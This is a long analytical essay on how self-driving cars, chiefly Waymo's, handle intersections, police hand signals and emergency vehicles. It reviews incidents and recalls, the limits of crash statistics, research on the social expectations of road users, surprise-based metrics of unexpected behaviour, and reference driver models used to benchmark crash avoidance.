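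A completed update isn't evidence that the problem is solved. NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

On the same day, Waymo filed another recall because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. As an interim fix, it took the cars off freeways altogether (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo could hardly avoid hand signals in the same way, because police can start directing traffic at any intersection where the lights fail or a crowd gathers.

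The crash also fits a complaint from the Austin police. Lieutenant William White told city officials that driverless cars were following traffic signals more than they followed officers directing traffic, according to The Austin Chronicle. The Texas Tribune (2026) also lists ignoring police officers among the cars' documented problems in the city. These accounts make it less likely that the crash was an isolated event. But officers remember the cars that ignored them better than the ones that obeyed, and neither account reports how often the cars obeyed.

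Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is a social activity and that developers will have to solve such cases one at a time as they meet them, much as human drivers do. The comparison with humans is only partly convincing. A person who understands why an officer's order still applies after a passing truck blocks the view will probably apply the same idea to a worker holding a stop sign at a building site. Waymo's update may or may not generalize that way. If it is a narrow rule about police officers, it won't help with the worker. If it comes from retraining on more examples, only tests with other people and other obstructions could show how widely it applies.

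### In the way of emergency crews

At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped across a street in Austin, blocking an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. Waymo and emergency officials confirmed this to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). The car was going to pick up a passenger nearby. In a video, it inches forward as a police car pulls up behind it, and an officer gets out to talk to the company through the car's speaker. At least a minute later, the car drives off into a parking garage.

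Accounts differ on how the car left. Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting* states that an officer had to get in and drive it away, which Axios' description of the video doesn't mention. Both could be true if the officer was at the wheel when the car left. The difference matters because a faster phone line would help if the car can recover with remote help, but if it can't, a police officer has to take time from other duties to move it.

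Drivers are expected to make way for an ambulance, and this car didn't do so in time. The video doesn't show whether the delay harmed anyone, and it can't show what went wrong in the software. Tandon and colleagues attribute the stall to perception and planning, but this is an educated guess, because from the pavement a car that hasn't detected a siren behaves much like one that has detected it but can't find room to move aside.

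Part of the failure may have been unrelated to the car's driving decisions. City staff in Austin expect robotaxi companies to set up a geofence, a digital boundary that keeps their cars out, about 1,000 feet (300 m) around a major emergency. The Austin Chronicle reports that on 1 March the geofence wasn't set up quickly and was much smaller than expected. If a full-size geofence had gone up in time, the car might never have reached the ambulance's route. But a geofence can't help the first crew on the scene, because someone has to know about the emergency before setting one up.

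A fire official in Austin said a Waymo car entered a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck. Tandon and colleagues collect older examples from California, including complaints by San Francisco's transport agency that robotaxis had blocked fire stations and entered emergency scenes. They drew their cases from news reports, a public hearing, a court case and city documents, so the cases show how stops can go wrong but not how often. One of the vehicles that got in a fire crew's way was a delivery robot, not a robotaxi.

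In a public letter on 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, warned developers of driverless systems that the agency had seen a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders, according to CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026). The letter is stronger evidence of a widespread problem than any single video, because the regulator sees reports from many companies and cities. But it doesn't establish that the cars share one technical fault. A car that ignores an officer and a car that freezes in front of an ambulance both interfere with first responders, but they may need opposite corrections.

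An earlier filing suggests that correcting a car's behavior to meet one expectation can make it violate another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report's description of the defect mentions features that Waymo designed to avoid impeding priority vehicles. Software meant to get the car out of the way also appears to have made it leave too early. The expectations to make way and to stay stopped would conflict directly if an ambulance were behind a car that an officer had told to stop.

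### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo's crash record looks much better than these incidents might suggest. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also reports a lower crash rate.

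A total for all serious crashes can hide how well a fleet handles intersections. A car that never drives drunk or falls asleep could have a very good total and still be mediocre at left turns. A breakdown by crash type, like the one Kusano and colleagues (2025) made for Waymo in a peer-reviewed comparison, is therefore more useful than the total for judging left turns.

Comparing the crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers requires a crash count and a mileage for each. The robotaxi count comes largely from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021, mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. IIHS explains that companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, or whether a human driver was on board. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but outsiders can't calculate a reliable crash rate for companies that don't publish theirs.

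Robotaxis have to be compared with humans doing the same kind of driving. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.5 on freeways, and drive equally far on each. Their overall rate is 1.25. A robotaxi fleet that stays in the city and has 1.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than the average human, even though it crashes 25% less often than humans on the same streets. A mismatched comparison can also make robotaxis look safer than they are, for example if they avoid the hardest intersections or stop running in bad weather. Minor crashes are also hard to compare, because robotaxi companies must report many bumps that human drivers never report to the police.

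Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would miss most of the incidents above. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for a minute adds nothing to the crash count. If a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits another car, a count of only the crashes that robotaxis were physically part of leaves that out too. A developer could also lower its crash rate by making its cars stop more readily, which would delay the people behind them. So the low crash rate and the complaints from fire crews can both be accurate.

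The incident record counts failures but not successes, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Ten cars ignoring an officer would be alarming if 100 cars had met one, but far less so if 100,000 had. To calculate that rate, a city or regulator would need to know how many dark traffic lights, hand signals and ambulances the cars encountered, including the times when nothing went wrong. The companies' driving logs are the natural place to find those numbers.

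The record also makes it hard to tell whether written rules or learned parts were at fault. A Waymo car could stall at a dark signal because its learned model generated only plans to wait, or because the separate checking layer rejected a sensible crossing that the model had generated. The two failures would look the same from outside the car. To identify the cause, an investigator would need the paths the model generated at that moment and the reason for each rejection by the checking layer.

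## What do people expect of a self-driving car at an intersection?

When a self-driving car waits to turn left on a green light, the driver behind may predict that it will creep forward or think that it should. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative one.

In Bicchieri's sense, someone who holds a normative expectation thinks that other people ought to follow a rule and believes that those people expect the same in return. A private opinion about good driving is therefore not enough, and neither is a driver's preference that everyone let him in first.

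Researchers don't always distinguish between the two types of expectation. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) defines socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and meeting the social expectations of other road users, in situations such as unprotected left turns. Those two aims conflict where local drivers routinely do something that others resent.

### Drivership

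Fraade-Blanar and colleagues use Bicchieri's distinction to define good driving, which they call Drivership. They add a third type, furtherance expectations, which are beliefs about what drivers could do to make the roads better. After a minor freeway collision, a driver may predict that the other driver will flee, but think that both ought to pull onto the shoulder. If both cars still run, taking the next exit before stopping could be even safer, because it lowers the chance of a second crash. Few drivers today would blame someone for not doing this, but it could become a normative expectation in time.

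The types can also coincide. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* points out that people expect some drivers to be drunk but think drivers ought to be sober, and that sober driving would also improve the roads.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues hold a self-driving car to the normative expectations that a society shares and that a car can feasibly meet. For example, an average car needs about 132 feet (40 m) to stop from 60 mph, so nobody can reasonably expect it to stop in 75 feet. They reject how people usually drive as a benchmark for obeying traffic law, because people break the law so often that the benchmark would be too lenient. They are also wary of requiring a car to follow hard-coded rules perfectly, since it sometimes has to break a rule to avoid harm or obey an officer.

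Safe but discourteous driving can qualify as Drivership, but courteous driving that is unsafe doesn't. For example, a car going straight might stop on a two-lane approach to let an oncoming driver turn left, and that driver may then pull out into the path of a car in the next lane. Putting safety before courtesy is sensible when someone could get hurt, but it's lenient on cautious robotaxis. One could qualify even if it sat behind the line through a whole green light with a queue growing behind it.

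Most of the paper's primary authors work at Waymo, which has an interest in how people define good driving. The company presents Drivership as support for its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are acceptably safe. Under the paper's approach, a risk can count as reasonable even if a severe collision follows, as long as the car drove properly. This is fair when another driver causes the crash, but a company that selects the expectations also helps set the standard for judging its own crashes. The feasibility limit raises a similar problem. Anyone can check a stopping distance, but the developer knows far more than outsiders about whether its software could learn to recognise a hand signal. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues do call for the public and policymakers to help settle what people expect, and their involvement would reduce this problem.

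### Ought drivers to finish the turn on amber?

Many drivers creep into the intersection on green and finish the turn on amber, so the empirical expectation is easy to establish. Whether they should depends partly on where they are, since the official handbook allows it in Manitoba but not in California. A driver who creeps forward in California breaks the official rule but may be doing what the driver behind wants.

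To find out whether a local norm supports creeping, a researcher would at least have to ask Californians whether a driver in that position ought to creep forward and whether they think other drivers expect them to. Counting the cars that creep can't answer either question.

People may have no settled expectation. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues limit Drivership to norms that most people follow, that strongly affect behaviour and that don't fade on their own. They say no norm has settled for hands-free phone calls. In a survey they cite, 19% of people thought such calls dangerous, yet 42% supported a law against them. If opinion about creeping is equally confused, Drivership includes no norm for the car to follow. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest that developers could grade a car's timing at a yellow light and its stopping place against the local norm, but they don't propose values for either.

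One possible furtherance expectation is that the car keeps its wheels straight while waiting to turn in the middle of the intersection. This makes it less likely to end up in the oncoming lane if someone hits it from behind. Many drivers don't keep their wheels straight, but a self-driving car could do so every time.

### What drivers prefer

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to three kinds of automated driving. Fifty licensed drivers from New York City drove in virtual reality through intersections with no traffic lights and a yield sign on each of the two approach roads. In each of 12 encounters, an automated car matched the participant's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car then used a neural network, trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers, to decide when to cross. A second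 version never yielded, and a third, which was meant to always yield, rolled slowly towards the intersection at a steady speed.

After each encounter, participants rated from 0 to 10 how closely the car's behaviour resembled real traffic, and rated on five-step scales how hesitant, stressed and relaxed they had felt. The last three rows of the table give differences from the responsive car.

| | Responsive car | Never yields | Always yields |
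|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (average) | 8.27 | 7.41 | 7.30 |
| Hesitance | baseline | about equal | 0.39 higher |
| Stress | baseline | 0.78 higher | 0.49 higher |
| Relaxation | baseline | 0.90 lower | 0.55 lower |

The responsive car did best overall, but people were no more hesitant around the car that never yielded. Some participants liked knowing that it would go, but 20 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless.

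When participants reacted strongly against the never-yielding car, the researchers asked whether its behaviour seemed familiar. All but two said it did, because they regularly encountered such driving in New York. One participant reached the intersection first, but the automated car went anyway. This participant reported being very stressed and rated the car 10 out of 10 for familiarity. The car met an empirical expectation about how drivers do behave but violated a normative one about how they should.

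The average ratings show the same problem. The car that always yielded and the car that never yielded had familiarity scores too close to tell apart statistically, but the one that never yielded was clearly more stressful. A criterion trained only on familiarity would give little basis for preferring one to the other.

The always-yielding car kept rolling, so participants couldn't tell whether it would stop, and one described it as pushy. The experiment is therefore good evidence against ambiguous yielding, but it doesn't show how people would react to a car that stopped clearly and early. It was also limited in that its participants were 27 years old on average and, because they wore headsets, faced no physical danger from the car.

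Zhou, Woodman and Su (2026) showed 103 UK drivers videos of simulated conflicts between an automated car and a human-driven one at places without signals. The videos varied who had priority (the automated car, the human or neither clearly), whether the two paths crossed or wove together, and whether the automated car drove aggressively or defensively. Drivers wanted the automated car to drive assertively when it had priority and to hold back when the human did. When priority was unclear, they generally preferred it to hold back, but they accepted aggressive driving when the paths crossed at low speed.

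Both studies are evidence against a car that always gives way, but their findings on right of way seem to conflict. In the British survey, the driving style people wanted depended on who had priority. In the New York study, legal priority had no overall effect on people's stress, relaxation or hesitance, although it changed how much each type of car made them hesitate.

The most likely explanation is that most of the New Yorkers didn't know who had priority. New York has the same yield-to-the-right rule as California. When asked how they decide whether to yield, 46 of the 50 participants mentioned who arrived first, 36 mentioned which way the other car meant to turn, and only four mentioned yielding to the right. Most believed that a car turning left must yield to a car going straight, whichever side that car comes from.

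That shared mistake could cause a crash. Suppose a self-driving car arrives from the right and wants to turn left, just as a human driver arrives from the left and wants to go straight. The law gives the self-driving car priority, but the human will probably think the self-driving car has to wait. If it goes first, the two may collide. Waiting would delay it by a few seconds but match what most local drivers believe it should do.

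### What experts recommend

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They wanted to know which human reasons should influence a car's choice of manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 categories, which range from broad ethical principles, through travel goals and interactions with other road users, to moment-by-moment control.

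The experts also considered a case away from intersections, in which an automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting, the opposite lane is empty, and solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. They also weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car may depart from a rule when following it strictly would undermine something more important.

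By that reasoning, a car in the middle of an intersection should finish its turn after the light goes red rather than stay in the way, which few people would dispute. Creeping forward in California is harder to justify, because it mainly saves time. The interviews don't show how much delay would justify breaking the rule. They are better evidence of which reasons a developer should consider than of what the public wants, especially since the researchers found many of the experts through their own professional networks.

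### How people predict another car's next move

A car that follows every norm can still cause trouble if people misjudge what it will do. For *Human predictions of another vehicle at an intersection*, a purely empirical master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sluimer (2025) showed thirty licensed drivers simulated scenes, 168 in all, of another car approaching an intersection. Each scene vanished after about five seconds, and the drivers then gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, that the car would go left, right or straight on.

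The car's heading and its position relative to the viewer mattered most. When the car had turned 10° to the left, the middle half of the ratings for "left" ran from 58% to 99%. When it pointed straight ahead, they ran from 8% to 30%. Indicators had less influence than Sluimer expected, particularly when the car wasn't directly ahead and travelling the same way. This may be partly because the indicators were hard to see on the laptop screen. Sluimer cites an earlier experiment with real traffic videos in which indicators were the most important cue.

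This complicates the advice to keep the wheels straight. A self-driving car that waits in the middle of the intersection pointing straight ahead is safer if someone hits it from behind, but an oncoming driver may be less sure that it is going to turn. The car can make up for this with its indicator, as long as the other driver sees it.

Participants were also much less certain about cars approaching from the side. Sluimer trained a model to reproduce their answers, and it matched 70.9% of them overall. When he trained and tested a model only on cars coming from the right, it matched 35.9%, although it had fewer examples to learn from. Some of this gap may remain even with more data, because people may expect different things in this situation. A developer who wants its car to do "what people expect" there may therefore have no single expectation to follow.

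### Cyclists, pedestrians and passengers

Most of this evidence comes from drivers, but cyclists and pedestrians are more vulnerable in a crash. For *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*, Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) held eight focus groups in the Bristol area, in which 65 people discussed pictures from the Highway Code.

Several of the cyclists wanted automated cars to follow the Code exactly. They complained that human drivers rarely left the recommended space when overtaking, and said they would feel safer if every car were programmed to leave it. One man had survived cycling in Bristol since 1975 by assuming that every driver would do something dangerous. But even the cyclists didn't all agree on the details, and one suggested that a car could pass closer if it slowed down.

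The experts' flexibility and the cyclists' strictness may conflict less than they appear to, because the cyclists cared most about rules that protect them. Many cyclists would probably approve of a car breaking one rule to keep another, such as by crossing a painted line on an empty road to give a cyclist more space. They would have less reason to approve of a car that cut across a cycle lane to finish its left turn before the light changed.

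Pedestrians also interpret slow cars differently from drivers. Sluimer describes an earlier simulator experiment in which pedestrians often thought a car moving at a low, steady speed was yielding, and made more dangerous crossings as a result. The New York drivers had found similar movement confusing. So if the self-driving car creeps through its left turn, the oncoming driver may hesitate while the pedestrian steps out. A full stop before the crossing would be clearer to the pedestrian, but the car would need enough room to stop without blocking the oncoming lane.

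Passengers are the least studied of these groups. The case in the expert interviews included a passenger who had to reach the office on time, but experts rather than passengers judged how much that should count. Because passengers choose which robotaxi to hire, a developer has a commercial reason to give their comfort and punctuality more weight than a cyclist would. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues partly answer this concern by pointing out that most people change roles, often within a week. Someone who would dislike a rule as a pedestrian has a reason not to support it as a driver. But some people never drive, and a child or a blind pedestrian can't swap places with the person in the car.

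### One place and another

These studies used different scenes and asked different questions, so it is hard to tell how far expectations differ between countries. The contrast between the British and New York drivers could come from culture or from differences between the experiments. For a fair comparison, researchers would show people in both places the same left turn and ask them the same questions.

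There are still good reasons to expect differences between driving cultures. Yang and colleagues were surprised by how their participants understood right of way, particularly those who had learned to drive in other cultures. They expect their responsive car to do worse in places with different habits. Its network was trained to fit in with one set of drivers and has no way to detect that the car has crossed a border.

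Expectations can also lag behind a change in the law. Britain recently gave pedestrians more priority at junctions. In *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions*, Poulter, O'Toole and Christie (2026) describe the effect on drivers' judgements as unclear. They ran two online studies to gauge how far drivers follow the new rule. A car trained on recordings from before such a change would learn the old habits, and one trained on recordings from soon afterwards might learn a mixture of old and new.

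### Do people want more from a machine?

The Bristol cyclists expected automated cars to obey the Highway Code more strictly than human drivers do. Their complaints suggest that they held both to the same standard, since they already thought that human drivers ought to leave more space. The difference was mainly in their empirical expectations, because they believed that a machine without impatience or anger would actually leave that space.

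This difference matters when a car turns at an amber light. A pedestrian who thinks nobody should rush a turn may watch human drivers carefully but relax when a driverless car approaches. If the car then rushes the turn as local drivers do, it surprises a pedestrian who trusted it not to. Ricci and colleagues go further and argue that automated cars will have to drive differently from human-driven ones, because otherwise they would not improve safety.

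Following the rules strictly also has limits. Ricci and colleagues describe a consultation in which the UK's law commissions asked whether automated cars should ever be allowed to mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. The responses were very mixed. One focus-group participant worried that a car programmed above all to be safe "might just shut down" among inconsiderate people. Several robotaxis have since stalled in San Francisco and Austin, which makes that worry look reasonable.

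What people say they want may also differ from what they do. TRL, a British transport research organisation, suggested that people might drive differently around automated cars if they knew the cars were cautious and law-abiding, such as by pulling out in front of one and trusting it to brake. TRL tested this in a simulator with a virtual copy of London's Greenwich Peninsula, varying how many cars were automated and how easy they were to recognise. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, most drivers didn't change their behaviour and still decided whether to pull out based on the size of the gap.

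This is some reassurance that drivers won't immediately exploit a polite car. But the participants had probably never shared a street with one, and people may need weeks of experience to learn what they can get away with. One of the New York participants recalled meeting Waymo cars at hilly intersections in San Francisco, where both sides would stop and wait for up to 30 seconds, and the human usually went first. A driver who has learned this may not wait next time.

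The New York experiment can't show how such habits develop, because each person met each kind of car only four times. Its published results include only ratings and comments, although the simulator also recorded steering, pedal use and head movements. Those recordings could show whether people who felt hesitant braked earlier.

### What a learned criterion would need

A human-expectation criterion needs both types of belief, for different purposes. To avoid hitting the driver who thinks a left-turning car must wait, the car has to predict what that driver will do, even if the driver's belief is mistaken. To decide whether its own manoeuvre is acceptable, it needs data on what people think it should do. If a developer trains one score on a mixture of the two, a high score could mean that people approve of a manoeuvre or just that they are used to it.

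So the wording of the question matters when a developer collects ratings. "Is this how cars normally behave here?" and "Should the car have done this?" would have produced opposite answers about New York's never-yielding car. The developer also has to tell raters whether the driver is a person or a machine, and record where each rater lives and whether they are judging as a driver, cyclist, pedestrian or passenger.

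The mix of raters can decide the result. If 60% of drivers but only 20% of pedestrians approve of creeping forward on green, approval in a sample of 90 drivers and 10 pedestrians is 56%, and the criterion favours creeping. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, approval falls to 40% and the criterion favours waiting, even though no one's opinion has changed. More data from the same two groups would not show which weighting is fair.

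Some conflicts are easier to resolve. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues and the interviewed experts all put safety ahead of courtesy, so a developer can exclude popular but dangerous manoeuvres from the learned score. Where the law is clear but drivers misunderstand it, the car can give up its priority without breaking any rule. The left turn in California is harder because the driver behind and the pedestrian may want different things, and the written rule may require something else. A developer could follow the written rule in such cases until there is evidence of a settled norm, or ask the state to decide, but averaging the answers into a score would settle the matter without anyone noticing.

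## Can a model of ordinary driving detect when a car does the unexpected?

A model trained on enough recordings of ordinary traffic can predict a road user's next movement. If the road user does something else, a program can calculate how far the movement departed from what the model predicted was likely. Researchers call this number surprise, and developers can use it to measure an empirical expectation without asking people for ratings.

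### From a prediction to a score

Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), who all work at Waymo, describe the method in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* and test it on recordings from Waymo's cars. They start with a neural network trained on real traffic to predict where each road user will be over the next few seconds, given the lanes, stop lines, traffic lights and everyone's recent movements. The network outputs a probability distribution over several possible routes, such as straight on or left, and over positions along each route. The positions are more spread out the further ahead the prediction goes.

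The program scores a car at a given moment by checking how much probability the network's prediction from a second or two earlier assigned to the car's actual position. The time between the prediction and the check is the history window.

Suppose a self-driving car is going straight through a green light, and an approaching car has its left indicator on. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model predict three actions instead of positions. It gives the approaching car a probability of 0.90 to yield, 0.09 to creep forward and 0.01 to go. The simplest measure, surprisal, is

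S(x) = −log₂ P(x),

where P(x) is the probability that the model gave to what happened. The unit is the bit, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. Yielding scores 0.15 bits, creeping 3.5 and going 6.6.

Surprisal is an awkward measure because it is above zero even when the most likely thing happens. If a car is equally likely to take any of four exits, it scores 2 bits whichever exit it takes, although none should surprise anyone. Surprisal also depends on bin size, because positions are continuous and the program has to divide the road into small bins first. Halving the bin size adds about a bit to every score.

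Residual information avoids both problems by comparing what happened with the most likely outcome:

R(x) = log₂( max P / P(x) )

Yielding now scores exactly 0, as does each of the four equally likely exits. The bin size cancels out. Residual information also depends on the model's confidence. If the predicted positions follow a bell curve, a car 2 m from the expected spot scores 2.9 bits when the standard deviation is 1 m and 0.7 bits when it is 2 m.

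Both measures look at where the car is now. A driver who has just braked hard is still almost exactly where the model expected, even though the forecast for a second later has changed a great deal. Bayesian surprise catches this by comparing two predictions about the same future moment, an older one P and an updated one Q:

B = Σ Q(x) log₂( Q(x) / P(x) )

The sum is over all possible outcomes. Its weakness is that it counts any change in the forecast, even changes nobody would find surprising, such as learning which of four equally likely exits a car will take.

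Dinparastdjadid and colleagues designed a fourth measure, antithesis, to leave those out. It uses the same sum but includes only unexpected outcomes that have become more likely. An outcome is unexpected if log P(x) is lower than its average under P.

The table gives scores in bits. In the second row, the approaching car is still at the line, but its wheels have turned and it has begun to accelerate, so the updated forecast is 0.10 to yield, 0.10 to creep and 0.80 to go. In the other rows, the updated forecast gives one action a probability of 1.

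| What happens | Surprisal | Residual information | Bayesian surprise | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car yields | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| It is about to go | 0.15 | 0 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| It goes | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| A car takes one of four equal exits | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Bayesian surprise and antithesis give earlier warning than surprisal and residual information. But they can miss a car that jerks sideways and then straightens up, because the movement leaves the forecast unchanged. The other two measures detect it.

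The cut-off in antithesis is also crude when there are few possible outcomes. If a model gives a car a 0.6 probability of going straight and a 0.4 probability of turning right, a right turn counts as unexpected and scores 1.3 bits, even though four in ten cars make it. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues note that a developer could adjust the threshold.

The measures were demonstrated on only two events, a car cutting in and a car stopping suddenly during a right turn. Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as intended, and longer history windows produced higher and earlier peaks. But both events were chosen because something surprising happened in them, so the demonstration can't show how often the measures raise false alarms in ordinary traffic.

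### The same turn in another city

In a city where drivers often jump the gap, the model might give the approaching car a 0.30 probability of going. The same turn then scores 1.7 bits instead of 6.6. The score is lower only because local drivers make the turn more often. The driver going straight still has just as little room, and the turn is no more legal.

Because the score depends on what drivers usually do, good driving can also score badly. If only one driver in 20 comes to a full stop at a particular stop sign, a full stop there scores 4.3 bits, more than creeping did in the left turn. That score is absurd as a judgement of the driver, but it does indicate that the driver behind may not expect the stop.

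The developer also has to decide which recordings count as local. If a model is trained equally on recordings from both cities, with nothing to distinguish the two, it gives jumping the gap a probability of about 0.16 and a score of 2.7 bits, which are wrong for both cities.

Other high scores come from information the model lacks. When a police officer waves a driver through a red light, a model with no input for hand signals will give the movement an extremely high surprise score, though everyone at the intersection finds it normal. A driver who stops for no reason on a parallel street also scores high without affecting anyone at the intersection. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues recognise that the measures need a filter for relevance but don't say how to build one.

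### Turning the score on the self-driving car

A self-driving car can itself surprise people. A developer can measure this by having the model predict the car's next movement from what an oncoming driver could have seen, then scoring what the car does against that prediction. The program can also score each candidate manoeuvre before the car moves. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest using such scores during development and on board the car.

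The more the model's predictions differ from people's own, the less accurately the score measures their surprise. The model learns mostly from human drivers. If many people expect a machine to drive more carefully than a person, as the Bristol cyclists did, a robotaxi that takes the same gaps as human drivers will get a low surprise score but still startle the people around it.

Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, developed a related measure at the chip company NVIDIA. It estimates how much other road users' movements would change if the car behaved differently:

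S(ξ) = D( F(ξ), F(G(ξ)) )

Here ξ is a recorded scene, F is a model that predicts everyone's movements, G edits the scene, and D measures the distance between the two predictions. In the version that worked best, G replaces the car's last few seconds with a short piece of other recorded driving, such as a lane change.

For D, Ding and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose an oncoming driver will cover 26 m in the next 2 s at a steady speed, or 20 m if they brake. The model gives braking a probability of 0.1 while the self-driving car waits at the line, but would give it 0.5 if the car had been creeping forward. Turning one prediction into the other means moving 0.4 of the probability by 6 m. The distance is squared, so the result is 0.4 × 6² = 14.4. If braking made a difference of only 1 m, the result would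 be 0.4. A measure based only on the probabilities would give the same result in both cases.

A high result means that others are watching the car closely enough for a change in its behaviour to matter. That is true of nearly any unprotected left turn, however well the car drives it, so a high result doesn't mean that the car surprised anyone. Ding and colleagues make the same point with the word "potential".

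Surprise potential was compared with human judgement. Five annotators each viewed 1,000 pairs of scenes and chose the more interactive scene in each pair. A reward model, a learned function that scores scenes, was trained to reproduce those choices and then used to rank a larger set. The ranking by surprise potential had a correlation of more than 0.82 with the reward model's ranking, where 1 would be identical order. Simple rules, such as the distance to the nearest road user, had correlations below 0.3.

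This is good evidence that surprise potential can find interactive scenes, though 0.82 may overstate how well it does so. That figure compares surprise potential with a model of the annotators, and both are built on a motion-prediction network, so some of the agreement may come from the shared design. The annotators also weren't judging whether the car had surprised anyone or driven well, so the result can't support using surprise potential to grade driving.

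Its clearest use is choosing what to test. Fewer than 10% of the scenes in the dataset involved much interaction. Ding and colleagues sorted the scenes by surprise potential and found that two planners they tested had less time to spare before a collision in the high-scoring ones. A developer with a million recorded trips through intersections could use this ranking to decide which to replay first.

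### Surprising, or just close?

Traffic engineers already had simpler ways to find risky moments. One is time headway, the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed of the vehicle behind. A 20 m gap at 10 m/s, for example, is a headway of 2 s. *Comparing Waymo’s ‘Surprise’-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics* (Mao, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, tested headway and the surprise measures on the same recordings. The recordings cover cut-ins on German highways, where one car changes lanes in front of another, and contain no intersections.

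Average precision states how well a score ranks events. It is 1 if every risky event comes ahead of every harmless one.

| Measure | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Time headway | 0.982 |
| Antithesis | 0.949 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.912 |
| Residual information | 0.781 |

Headway performed best, but the definition of a risky event favoured it. Mao labelled the events by inspecting plots of the vehicles' paths and had no crash records to check the labels against. The labels were deliberately inclusive and covered cut-ins that merely left two cars close together. Mao cited a boundary of 3 s when counting one borderline event, with a headway of 2.7 s, as critical. A measure of headway will do well against labels that rest partly on headway, so the result doesn't show that headway is better at predicting crashes.

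The surprise measures were also at a disadvantage because Mao based their predictions on a formula that assumes every car keeps its current speed and direction, not on a network trained on traffic. Even a gentle, well-signalled lane change departs from those predictions. At an intersection, the same formula would make every ordinary turn look surprising.

The ranking of the three surprise measures is more trustworthy because all three used the same predictions and labels. The antithesis measure ranked first, which fits its purpose of ignoring harmless new information.

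Mao also counted how often the two approaches flagged the same cut-ins. Of 1,225 that at least one of them flagged, both flagged 941, headway alone flagged 275 and surprise alone flagged 9. Part of this apparent agreement came from a shared filter, because both methods discarded any cut-in where the car behind wasn't the faster one. The surprise thresholds had originally picked out 3,396 lane changes, and a final check on gaps and closing speed removed 2,446 of them, so most of the lane changes flagged as unusual were not close calls.

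Surprise and closeness don't always occur together at an intersection either. In the city where drivers jump the gap, a turn 30 m in front of an oncoming car scores only 1.7 bits of surprise but forces the other driver to brake hard. A car that stops on green with nobody nearby scores high but endangers no one. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest counting an event as a traffic conflict only if it is both close and surprising. This would remove many false alarms, such as a cyclist who deliberately passes just behind a moving car. But it could also exclude dangerous turns like the one above, because they are unsurprising where drivers routinely make them.

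### How would a competent driver have responded?

A surprise score can mark the moment when another driver's behaviour became unexpected. To judge what the self-driving car did next, engineers need a reference driver model, a benchmark for how a competent human would respond. They can simulate the same conflict with the car's software and with the reference driver, then compare the crashes.

Waymo's established model is NIEON, a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It leaves out drunk and distracted drivers, so it sets a higher standard than the average driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the model's response time comes from a straight-line fit to data from drivers who were looking at the road. It depends on the ramp-up time, roughly how long the surprising evidence takes to build up.

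With made-up numbers, the line might give a response time of 0.5 s plus half the ramp-up time. The reference driver would then respond after 0.7 s to an oncoming car that lurches across the lane in 0.4 s, and after 1.5 s to one that drifts across over 2 s. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the constant. Lowering it by 0.2 s gives a reference driver travelling at 13 m/s another 2.6 m in which to brake, enough to avoid some crashes that had looked unavoidable. Waymo chooses the constant based on the level of risk it considers acceptable, so the benchmark depends on a judgement about safety as well as on measurements of people.

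NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that also covers whether the driver brakes, steers or does both. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo developed it together. In June 2026 Waymo announced the paper's publication in *Nature Communications* and introduced the model as ReD, for Reference Driver. Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes, and has released the research code under a non-commercial licence so that academics can check the model.

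Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep their experience close to what they expect and prefer. Surprise in this model therefore comes from more than failed predictions about other cars. An approaching collision also increases surprise, because the simulated driver strongly prefers not to crash.

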